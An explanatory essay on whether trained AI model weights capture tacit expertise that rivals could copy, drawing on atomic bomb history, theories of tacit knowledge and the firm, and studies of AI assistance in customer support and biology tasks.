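# Does AI make expertise easy to steal? Tacit knowledge and copyable model weights

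## Tacit knowledge, model weights and the question

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot. It has long slowed attempts to copy technology, because a rival who obtains the plans must still learn what they leave out from experienced people or work it out independently. Artificial intelligence may weaken that protection. A trained AI model's abilities depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer keeps in files, which can be copied exactly. If those files now contain skill that once existed only in people, a rival could acquire it in hours. Researchers disagree about how much of the developer's advantage the rival would also gain.

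### A bomb that was hard to copy

The spread of the atomic bomb is a well-documented case in which plans were not enough. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, published a study of it in 1995, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They drew on histories of the national programmes and interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

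The physicists who started the American project expected the design work to be easy. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico, because once there was enough plutonium the rest would be obvious. The first staffing plan had places for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from practical engineering that had seemed trivial in theory.

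The Soviet Union then tried to copy the result. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who was spying for Moscow, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, judged it safer to copy this bomb than to finish a Soviet design. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton had asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later recalled that his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

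Britain started with more knowledge, since over twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to skip the laborious part of development. They could list the bomb's components and state its principle, but they had only a sketchy idea of how to make some of the parts. The work lasted from 1947 to 1952 and produced a bomb that differed from the American one. In 1944 the planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors. By 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on weapons alone.

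Missing know-how does not account for all of those years. Both countries had to produce plutonium, which is a huge industrial job even for those who know how, and the Soviet Union had to do it in a country wrecked by war. The British project also had to compete with other parts of the state for skilled staff. Four and five years are therefore better read as upper limits on the delay caused by missing know-how. Fuchs's papers also helped the Soviet team by giving it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. The first test of every foreign programme seems to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their thesis. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

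The remaining difficulty is still substantial, since two capable teams with a detailed description had to redo most of the work. According to the study, written instructions always have gaps that readers fill from experience, so a reader needs a technical background close to the writer's. A follower who already employs people with that background loses less by working from documents.

### What people know and cannot tell

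The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that there are things "we know but cannot tell". The version people usually quote, "we can know more than we can tell", is from *The Tacit Dimension*. For example, most people can recognize a familiar face at a glance, but any description they give of it would also fit many strangers.

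Polanyi's explanation is based on the difference between attending to something and relying on it. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments without noticing them. Shifting attention to the adjustments disrupts the ride. Teaching has the same difficulty. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but cannot use that knowledge until they have learned, through practice at the bedside, to recognise the disease in a patient. The student has to learn by their own effort what the teacher's words leave out.

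MacKenzie and Spinardi were interested in how knowledge moves, and their definitions reflect that. Codified knowledge, which they call "explicit", is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can, so documents and files alone cannot transmit it. By this definition, tacit knowledge is both unarticulated and impossible to send without sending a person. These properties occur together in human experts, but model weights may have only the first, because a weight file is easy to send even though nobody has put into words what it enables the model to do.

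Knowledge that has not been made explicit poses a very different obstacle from knowledge that cannot be, and Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, spent decades separating the two. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) identifies three kinds of tacit knowledge.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down but has not. The holder may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. For example, a grandmother's recipe may omit resting the dough because everyone in her kitchen always rests it. Collins found a scientific example in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a type of laser already working in America. Thornton (2013) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had talked to someone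 with a working laser. Some of them had also copied a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton objects that this can hardly count as knowledge if no one in the chain had it. That seems right about the word "knowledge", but the lead still worked, so a faithful copy can carry over a feature that matters even if no one can name it.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi worked out that, to stay balanced, a rider leaning by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No person can ride by doing that calculation, but Collins points out that a robot with quick enough reactions might. He therefore thinks people could, in principle, make this kind of knowledge explicit.

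*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Examples include the rules of a living language and what a cyclist needs in city traffic as well as balance, such as a sense of what other road users expect and what a driver's glance means. People learn this knowledge by spending time among those who already have it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins sees no way of making it explicit "as far as we can foresee". In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) doubt that language models can acquire it, because experts at the frontier of a science share so much of it in conversation.

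Most real skills mix somatic, relational and collective tacit knowledge. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but deciding how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on collective judgement. AI research has an unusual balance of the three. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, so it involves little somatic knowledge and little of the trouble with materials that delayed the bomb-makers. It involves plenty of relational knowledge, such as a setting that everyone on a team uses and no one has documented. A shared sense of which experiments are worth running looks more like collective knowledge.

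### From training to a file

A language model is a long chain of simple arithmetic. At each step, the computer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds up the results. Engineers choose the arrangement of the steps, called the model's architecture, but not the weights, which start out random.

Training sets them. A program feeds the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The program measures how far the prediction was from the token that actually came next, works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly different, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

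new weight = old weight − η × (∂error / ∂weight)

Here η is a small step size, and the derivative ∂error/∂weight is the rate at which the error changes as that one weight changes. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text. Later rounds of training adjust the same numbers to favour answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. The developer then freezes the weights and saves them to a file. Nobody writes a skill into the file as a set of instructions.

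The file is large by household standards and small beside what went into it. Its size is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, here simply the weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

The same model takes two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which preserves more precision. A portable drive can hold either version. A steady connection of one gigabit per second would move the one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) in 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. Training a model costs far more than copying it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation's report on protecting weights, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now long out of date,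 but the difference in cost does not depend on them.

A model file does nothing until someone runs it, a process called inference. The computer splits the input into tokens, passes them through the chain of arithmetic, obtains a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This takes specialised chips with enough fast memory to hold the weights. RAND named only two things that someone with a copied file would still need to misuse the model. They were compute for inference, which it estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens at 2024 prices, and the architecture, which a skilled person might infer from the structure of the weights.

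That short list suits RAND's purpose of judging the danger of misuse, but long tasks require more. Weights alone turn text into more text. To repair a program or run an experiment, a model also needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory, instructions and files. If the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens it and returns the contents. The harness also runs the tests, returns the error messages and keeps notes when a job exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. Because the harness is also software, it is just as copyable as the weights, but it is not part of the weight file.

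### What a leading developer holds

Weights are one of several things that put a developer ahead, and the others differ in how easily they travel.

| Asset | What it consists of | Is it a file? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training has fixed | Yes, often a terabyte or more |
| Harness | Tools, memory and instructions around the model | Yes, separate from the weights |
| Data | Text, code, human ratings and practice tasks for training | Yes |
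| Algorithmic insights | Techniques that make models better or cheaper to build or run | Partly: some are in code and notes, some in researchers' heads |
| Compute | Chips, and running time on them | No |
| Staff | People with the skill to choose, design, run and interpret experiments | No |
| Organisational context | What the organisation knows about its own systems, projects, people and past mistakes | Partly: records hold some, colleagues remember the rest |

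How hard an asset is for a rival to get doesn't depend only on whether it is a file. RAND observed that developers often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so rivals can assemble much of the same material. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to carry out in memory, and many employees need to know it to do their jobs. Algorithmic insights can leave in the same way, and they may be worth more or less to a rival than the weights. Compute is the clearest opposite case, because knowing exactly which chips the leader owns doesn't give a rival those chips.

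### Does copying the file copy the lead?

A lead here is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. When the United States tested its bomb in 1945, it had a four-year lead over the Soviet Union, even though the Soviets already had Fuchs's description of the bomb.

The answer for AI is not obvious, as an invented example shows. Suppose a follower needs twelve months to match the leader's current model by its own efforts. Instead, it obtains the weights and has them running within a month, so the lead for that model drops from twelve months to one. Meanwhile, the leader builds a successor in six months. If the follower can develop the copied model as fast as the leader, it matches the successor in month seven, and the lead stays at one month. If it needs three times as long because it lacks chips or experienced people, it matches the successor in month nineteen, thirteen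 months after the leader built it.

In general, if d is the delay in getting the copy to run, T the time the leader takes over the next model, and k the number of times longer the follower takes over the same step, the lead at the next model is

lead = d + (k − 1) × T

which gives 1 + (3 − 1) × 6 = 13 months for the slow follower. Without the copy, the twelve-month gap would take the place of d and the lead would have grown to 24 months. The theft saved eleven months and still left the follower further behind than it had been at the start.

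The answer then depends on k, and on whether the copied weights can themselves lower it. Unlike a stolen blueprint, a copied model with research skill might do part of the work of building its own successor, making up for some of the experienced staff the follower lacks. It would have to do that work on the follower's chips, in the follower's harness and without the leader's organisational context, and people disagree about how much those limits would hold it back.

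## The theoretical argument that AI makes skill copyable

Copied weights would help a slow follower most if they contained the experienced judgement that its own staff lacked. The theoretical case for expecting this draws on labour economics, security research and the study of firms. It runs as follows:

1. Much of the skill that slowed earlier attempts to copy technology lived in people and was missing from their documents.
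2. Training moves some of that skill into a model's weights.
3. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them whole, at little cost.
4. A copy performs as well as the original.
5. Therefore a leader whose advantage rested on such skill loses one of its protections.

The conclusion is modest. A leader can lose this protection and stay ahead, because other things may protect it too.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Histories like those of the bomb and the laser show where the skill used to be held, provided the historian can tell whether a project lacked know-how or materials. To test whether training moves skill into weights, an experimenter needs tasks that newcomers can't complete from written instructions alone. The experimenter can then compare the model with experienced people and with newcomers who have the instructions. If the model did no better than the newcomers, that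 would be evidence against the premise. The time needed to copy the weights can be calculated from file sizes and network speeds, and is a few hours. Checking that a copy matches the original requires running the same weights in two places, and the test is most informative when the second place has different chips, a different harness and different staff.

The conclusion also requires comparing followers who have the leader's weights with similar followers who don't. Historical cases rarely allow this comparison, because nobody can observe what a thief would have achieved without the theft.

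### Learning a skill that nobody can state

For most of the history of computing, programmers had no good way to give a machine a skill that the people who had it could not explain. A conventional programmer has to spell out every step, and so cannot program a task whose rules nobody knows. David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named this obstacle in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He used it to explain why computers had taken over so much bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, where the rules are explicit, but so little work that calls for judgement, flexibility or common sense.

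Two other economists, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, had described the programmer's difficulty much earlier, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They compared a researcher who builds a computer model of a human skill with a student who learns the skill from an instructor. Both hope that words will convey how the performance works, but both have to work out much of it by trial and error.

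A program can learn a skill from examples even when people cannot put the skill into words. Autor uses the example of recognising a chair. A rule that requires legs, a seat and a back excludes some chairs, while a looser rule includes some tables. People who cannot fix the rule can still sort photographs into chairs and other things, and a program can adjust its weights until its sorting matches theirs.

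In symbols, let f be the expert's unstated way of judging, let x₁, x₂ and so on be the cases, and let yᵢ = f(xᵢ) be the expert's judgement of case i. A teacher who relies on words has to state f. Training needs only the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). It searches for weights w that make the total error small:

E(w) = Σᵢ error(g_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here g_w(xᵢ) is the answer that a model with weights w gives to case i. If the search succeeds, g_w behaves much like f on those cases, even though nobody has written f down.

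For a language model, the cases are stretches of text and the "judgements" are the tokens that came next. Nelson and Winter describe how someone practised in algebra rearranges an equation. The person sees a useful rearrangement and writes it down, often making several changes at once, without thinking "distributive law, rearrange terms, factor out x". Each line of the solution still ends up on paper, so a model that learns to predict the next line in many thousands of solutions is trained to make the choices that the writers made without explaining them.

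This only works if the judgements are recorded and new cases resemble the recorded ones. A published paper describes the experiment that worked but rarely the ones the team dropped after a conversation, so research judgement leaves less of a record than algebra does. Many different functions can also fit the same examples but give different answers on new ones. Autor reported that some researchers suspected machine learning would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. That was before large language models, and only tests of current systems can show how much of the suspicion still holds.

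### Many heads, one file

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that digital information was already very easy to copy, so AI is unlikely to make copying much easier. But a single copy may do more damage, because training can bring together in one model what people held in their heads or organisations kept in many separate places.

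Lohn's main example is a model trained on a large collection of classified documents. Agencies now keep such documents in compartments with different permissions, so it is hard to assemble the whole collection. In Lohn's view, copying the model would be similar to stealing everything in its training data. Another example is a personal assistant that learns its owner's preferences by observing everything the owner does. An intruder could then copy information that nobody collects today.

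The comparison with stealing all the training data is probably too strong for a large general model. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, come to 60 terabytes, and a one-terabyte weight file cannot hold all of that word for word. A model trained repeatedly on a small collection may reproduce much more of it. Losing the exact wording matters less for skill, since an experienced engineer is still skilled after forgetting most of the textbooks. Lohn describes all these assessments as preliminary, and they are arguments about what could happen, not measurements of how much expertise a given model contains.

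Lohn also argues that a country that is ahead because it employs many exceptional experts would stand out less if others gained access to AI with comparable expertise. This would be true whether the others stole, rented or built the AI, so theft is only one way the country could lose its advantage.

### The Codifier's Curse

The skill in a model does not all come from text that people wrote for other purposes. Experts also pass it on while they supervise AI systems. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the "Codifier's Curse" and include it in their equation for the growth of knowledge:

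K̇_total = δ(A + K_IP)(T_nm + T_m)_R&D + βT_nm

The symbols have these meanings:

- K_total is the total stock of knowledge, equal to A + K_IP. The dot over the K means its rate of growth.
- A is public knowledge, such as published papers and open-source weights.
- K_IP is proprietary knowledge, such as a firm's own data, its logs of unusual cases and the weights it has adapted to its work.
- T_m is the share of human time that goes to measurable work, meaning tasks that organisations can measure and codify.
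- T_nm is the share that goes to work they cannot yet measure, including much of the steering and checking of AI systems.
- The subscript R&D limits the time in that bracket to research and development.
- δ is the productivity of research.
- β is the capture rate, or how efficiently digital systems record what people do when they intervene.

The part before the plus sign is deliberate research, in which people use existing knowledge to produce more. Catalini and colleagues call the other part, βT_nm, "tacit extraction". When an expert corrects a model's mistake, scores its answer or refines a contract it drafted, the system can keep the result as training data. Any number of copies of a model can then use the recorded solution, while the expert can work on only one problem at a time. Experts earn a premium for handling cases that standard systems get wrong, and each case they resolve becomes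 an example for the next system. One expert's refusal to do this work changes little, because someone with similar experience will usually take the fee.

As an invented example, suppose that A + K_IP is 100, δ is 0.05 and a fifth of human time goes to research. Research then adds 0.05 × 100 × 0.2 = 1 unit of knowledge per period. If β is 2 and T_nm is 0.3, extraction adds another 0.6. Doubling the stock of knowledge doubles research's contribution to 2 units, but extraction still adds 0.6. In this model, extraction matters most where there is little recorded knowledge to build on.

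The equation is a modelling assumption, and its extraction term fits poorly with the explanation. The term counts hours of work but not the experience of the person doing it, so an hour of a novice's checking adds as much knowledge as an hour of a master's. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues multiply time by a stock of human experience, S_nm, to get a person's effective capacity for unmeasured work. An extraction term of βS_nmT_nm would match their explanation better. A constant β also means that the system learns as much from the millionth correction as from the first, which seems unlikely.

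The distinction between A and K_IP helps in thinking about theft. Catalini and colleagues treat proprietary knowledge as something its owner can keep others from using. A thief who copies it ends that exclusivity, and gains more if the firm has recorded a large share of its experts' judgement. That judgement was much harder to steal when it was only in the experts' heads.

### Codifying for colleagues and for rivals

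Firms faced a version of this problem long before AI. Nelson and Winter distinguish a firm that replicates its own success from a rival that imitates it. A firm opening a second plant can use the first as a template. New staff can train beside people who already do the job and check the original plant when something goes wrong. An imitator can't enter an uncooperative competitor's plant, so it has to work out the missing details itself or hire away some of the staff.

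Even a template does not guarantee a good copy. Nelson and Winter quote Polanyi's recollection of a new machine for blowing light bulbs, imported into Hungary, which failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb while an identical machine worked in Germany. Workers can also make copying harder, because some are good at their jobs but bad at teaching them, and others don't want to reveal how easy the work is or which short cuts they take.

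A firm can reduce these difficulties by writing more down and simplifying the work, but this may also help its competitors. Winter's *Knowledge and Competence as Strategic Assets* (1987) argues that the features of know-how that prevent it from leaking also tend to make it harder for the firm to transfer. Kogut and Zander's *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology* (1992) describes the resulting paradox that a firm makes its technology easier to imitate when it grows by replicating it.

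Their later studies support the part about internal transfer better than the part about imitation. *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (Kogut and Zander, 2003; first published in 1993) examined 82 cases in which firms transferred the ability to manufacture Swedish innovations to other countries. The harder the technology was to codify and teach, the more likely firms were to transfer it to wholly owned subsidiaries. A companion study, *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (Zander and Kogut, 1995), found that codification and ease of teaching affected how quickly a capability moved within the firm. The time competitors took to imitate the product depended instead on how far they already shared the relevant manufacturing knowledge and how continuously the innovator improved the product or process.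 A leader in AI might likewise stay ahead after a leak by improving quickly, especially if its rivals lacked the background to do the same.

Weights are an extreme case of the dilemma in that copying them takes almost no effort or understanding. Human know-how is expensive to transfer. Kogut and Zander cite a 1977 study by the economist David Teece, who estimated that transfer accounted for between 2% and 59% of total costs in 27 projects. The cost fell with repetition and with the recipient's experience. A developer copies its weights whenever it starts the model on another group of machines, and an intruder's copy works just as well. Encryption and access controls can keep the intruder from getting a usable file, but if they fail, the intruder can run the model without having to learn from the developer first.

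Model weights break a pattern that Rivkin (2001) found in *Reproducing Knowledge* by simulating firms that copy successful strategies. Rivals could imitate simple strategies as easily as owners could replicate them, and very intricate strategies were hard for both to copy. Owners had an advantage only at moderate complexity, and only if they had better information about the original success. Weights are far more intricate than a business strategy, yet their owner can copy them perfectly without knowing how the numbers interact. A rival without the file has no practical way to work those numbers out. The owner's advantage in reproducing the model is therefore very large until the file leaks, when it almost disappears, so the owner now has to rely on security instead of the difficulty of the knowledge.

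Copying a model's weights does not copy the ability to make the next model. In Nelson and Winter's terms, someone with stolen weights can replicate the model but can still only imitate the organisation that trained it. The organisation's routines for choosing data, finding faults and settling disagreements are in its staff and records, and the weights probably contain only traces of them.

Even an identical copy of a model may do the same job worse if the new user lacks the original harness and the files the model used to consult, because its inputs will be different. Still, a model depends less on local conditions than a bulb machine does on the quality of its glass, because the model's inputs are digital and other people can copy them too. With the same inputs and settings, two copies do the same arithmetic, apart from small rounding differences between chips and any deliberate randomness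 in choosing tokens.

### Can a model know what a community knows?

Collins disputes the premise that training can move the most important skill into a model's weights. In his view, collective tacit knowledge stays current only in people who keep taking part in the community. Members of a scientific field constantly revise which results they find convincing, whose measurements they trust and which anomalies they ignore. A record of their past decisions does not determine how they would treat a new case.

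Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch developed the point for machines in *The Shape of Actions* (1998). They separated actions that people can perform with the same movements every time, such as a golf swing, from actions that people must vary with the social setting, such as writing love letters, where sending the same letter every week would soon defeat the purpose. A machine can reproduce the golf swing by copying the movements, but to write a love letter it would need to know how the reader will take it now.

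Some of Collins's own work suggests a reply. After years of talking with gravitational-wave physicists, he answered a set of technical questions in writing, and so did one of the physicists. Nine experts in the field then tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins's. Collins calls this ability "interactional expertise", and he had acquired it through language without doing the physicists' work. The result suggests that a person can learn much of a community's judgement through language. It is weaker evidence about models, because Collins learned from live conversation and models train mostly on recorded text.

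A better reply is that any community knowledge missing from the thief's copy of the model is also missing from the leader's, so people on both sides have to supply it. If a follower's researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences as the leader's, they belong to the same scientific community and can supply much of the missing judgement, keeping it up to date as the field changes. They cannot supply what the leader's team has learned by working together in private. Collins's objection is therefore a reason to expect less skill in the stolen weights, but the missing knowledge protects a leader most when the follower is isolated from the field.

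### Who has the rest of the business?

Teece's objection is to the assumption that a firm loses its advantage once its skill is copied. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), he argued that an innovator's profit often depends on complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to bring an innovation to market, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service. By this reasoning, a thief with a perfect copy of a model could still gain little from it without customers, a harness, support staff and, above all, compute.

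But Teece's theory mainly explained why innovators lose. One of his cases is EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner, a machine that combines X-ray images into a cross-section of the body. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its market leadership within six years and had left the business within eight. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing, which EMI was poorly placed to provide. Competitors such as General Electric could work out how to build a scanner and could already provide those services. The same reasoning suggests that stolen weights would be worth little to a small group with no infrastructure and much more to a large technology company or a government with its own data centres.

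Teece also distinguishes generic assets, which a firm can buy or rent on ordinary terms, from specialised ones, which it has to build around the innovation. A thief may be able to rent servers or use a publicly available harness, but a sales network that hospitals or banks trust takes longer to build, as do internal records that a model can use. In Teece's account, tacit knowledge helps make an innovation hard to imitate. If AI turns more of that knowledge into files, the holders of complementary assets become more important, whether they are the original developers or their rivals.

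Profit is also a poor measure of what a stolen model is worth to a government that wants it for intelligence work or weapons research. Such a government does not need to win customers, and it may already employ the specialists who would use the results. It still needs the means to run the model at a useful scale. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, the cost of automating a task depends on compute multiplied by knowledge, so a follower with all of the leader's knowledge and a tenth of its compute would face ten times the leader's cost.

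## Experiments on whether models pick up unspoken skill

A follower can get the leader's expertise by stealing model weights only if training has put that expertise into the weights. Customer support is a good place to test this, because every conversation leaves a transcript and workers in the same job vary widely in skill.

### A support tool trained on the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Sessions averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time diagnosing the problem. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an AI assistant that read each chat live, suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents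 could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

The assistant's supplier started with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. Chats by top performers counted for more. In the sum of errors that training minimises, each error therefore gets a multiplier, cᵢ:

E(w) = Σᵢ cᵢ × error(g_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

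Here xᵢ is the conversation so far, yᵢ is what the agent wrote next, g_w(xᵢ) is the model's suggestion, and cᵢ is larger when the agent was one of the best. Good agents do many things they would struggle to state as rules, like knowing when to ask another question before offering a fix or how to calm an angry customer.

Only two people trained agents to use the tool, and the budget was limited, so members of the same team received it at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used those differences to estimate its effect:

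y_it = δ_t + α_i + β × AI_it + γX_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of problems that agent i solved per hour in month t. The term δ_t covers anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season, α_i is the agent's usual level, and X_it is the agent's time in the job. AI_it changes from 0 to 1 when the agent gets the assistant, so β measures the assistant's effect. The error term ε_it is the variation the other terms don't explain. The estimate of β was 0.30 problems per hour, a 15% increase on the earlier average of 1.97.

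Managers chose which agents got the tool first, which could have inflated its measured effect if they favoured strong agents. The result held when the researchers used the date a team first got access instead of each agent's own date. An earlier pilot, which randomly gave the tool to about half of some 50 workers, found an effect in the same direction. However, the control group's records were missing, so the researchers had to compare the pilot users with everyone else who lacked the tool.

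Novices and weaker agents gained most from the assistant. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

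We would expect this pattern if the tool was passing on the habits of the best agents, who would gain little from advice based on what they already did. The wording of the chats also fits this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored the similarity of agents' text from 0 to 1. The similarity between strong and weak agents held steady at 0.55 without the assistant and rose to 0.61 with it. A strong agent's own chats from before and after the tool arrived had a similarity of only 0.67, so the rise closed about half of the gap that could reasonably be closed. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since the customers' questions may also have changed.

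Occasional software outages made it possible to test whether agents had learned from the assistant or were merely copying its suggestions. During these outages, agents who normally had the assistant still finished their chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first received it. The benefit was small after one month with the tool and larger after three. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Some of the best agents' skill had apparently passed into the model and then to other agents. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy, and they cover only chat length, not whether the agent solved the problem.

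Some of the gain may have come from sources other than tacit knowledge. The tool's links to technical documents save time by finding codified knowledge, and GPT-3 could already write fluent English before it was trained on support chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents who had the tool with agents who didn't. To isolate what the best agents contributed, the researchers would have needed a second version of the tool trained without those agents' chats.

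*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that an assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days. It also disrupted the work of top performers. A model may sometimes pass on a good agent's manner more than their ability to find the fault. The American company's results don't rule this out, because most of the measured gain was in speed. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

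The assistant also needed examples to learn from. It saved the most time, about 14%, on moderately rare problems, which were common enough in its training data for it to learn but which individual agents had not seen often enough to learn themselves. On the rarest problems it saved 11%, and where it had too little training data it offered no suggestion. A thief who copied this model would get the best agents' handling of familiar problems but would still need someone who could deal with new kinds.

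### Troubleshooting questions in virology

Laboratory science involves more of the know-how that the laser-builders were slow to acquire, such as knowing why a procedure that looks right on paper keeps failing. Jasper Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It covers practical methods and faults of this kind but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model taking the test must pick out every true one.

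*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of early 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 open-weight models, meaning those whose developers have published the weights, on the 107 questions that need no image. Experts had scored 21.1% on these questions. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%.

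An expert score of 21% looks alarmingly low, but the marking is strict. Reflection AI used this rule:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model chose. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so one wrong choice loses the whole question. If every question had seven statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the questions right. A score of 56% would need about 92% accuracy on each statement. On these assumptions, the models make fewer than half as many mistakes as the experts, which is a large lead but smaller than it looks from the raw scores.

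Zhang and colleagues explain that experts who set the human baselines for such tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except language models and colleagues. This matters for theft because if experts with the internet still missed most of the questions, the answers can't have been easy to find. But the virologists who wrote the test put the answers into words, so the test measures know-how that people could write down but mostly haven't, or have left scattered across many places.

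A high score doesn't show whether a model inferred this know-how from examples or collected it from obscure pages where someone had recorded it. Someone who steals the model gets the answers either way, so the distinction is mostly philosophical unless any patient beginner could find the same pages. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to that possibility. They gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the virology test. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems under one of the two conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

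Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, so some of the models' skill was lost when beginners used them. The groups were small, participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found answers to two of the public tests online, but a fourfold difference is hard to explain by patience or expectation. The result is good evidence that the models held usable knowledge that beginners could not put together themselves in the time they had.

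### Beginners at the bench

Written tests do not include hands-on laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied such work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in a working laboratory. They recruited 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence but use harmless materials. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them.

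The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. The main outcome was how many participants finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
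|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Finished cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Finished cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimate for a typical task, all results pooled | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The brackets in the last column give either a 95% interval or P, the probability of a gap at least that large if the models had made no difference. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the first row is consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. The pooled estimate is more informative, with about an 85% chance that models helped and a benefit of more than 2.6 times unlikely, but the researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

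Participants with models were ahead of the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they finished cell culture about six days sooner. The trial was too small to show whether these leads would result in more completed projects. Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

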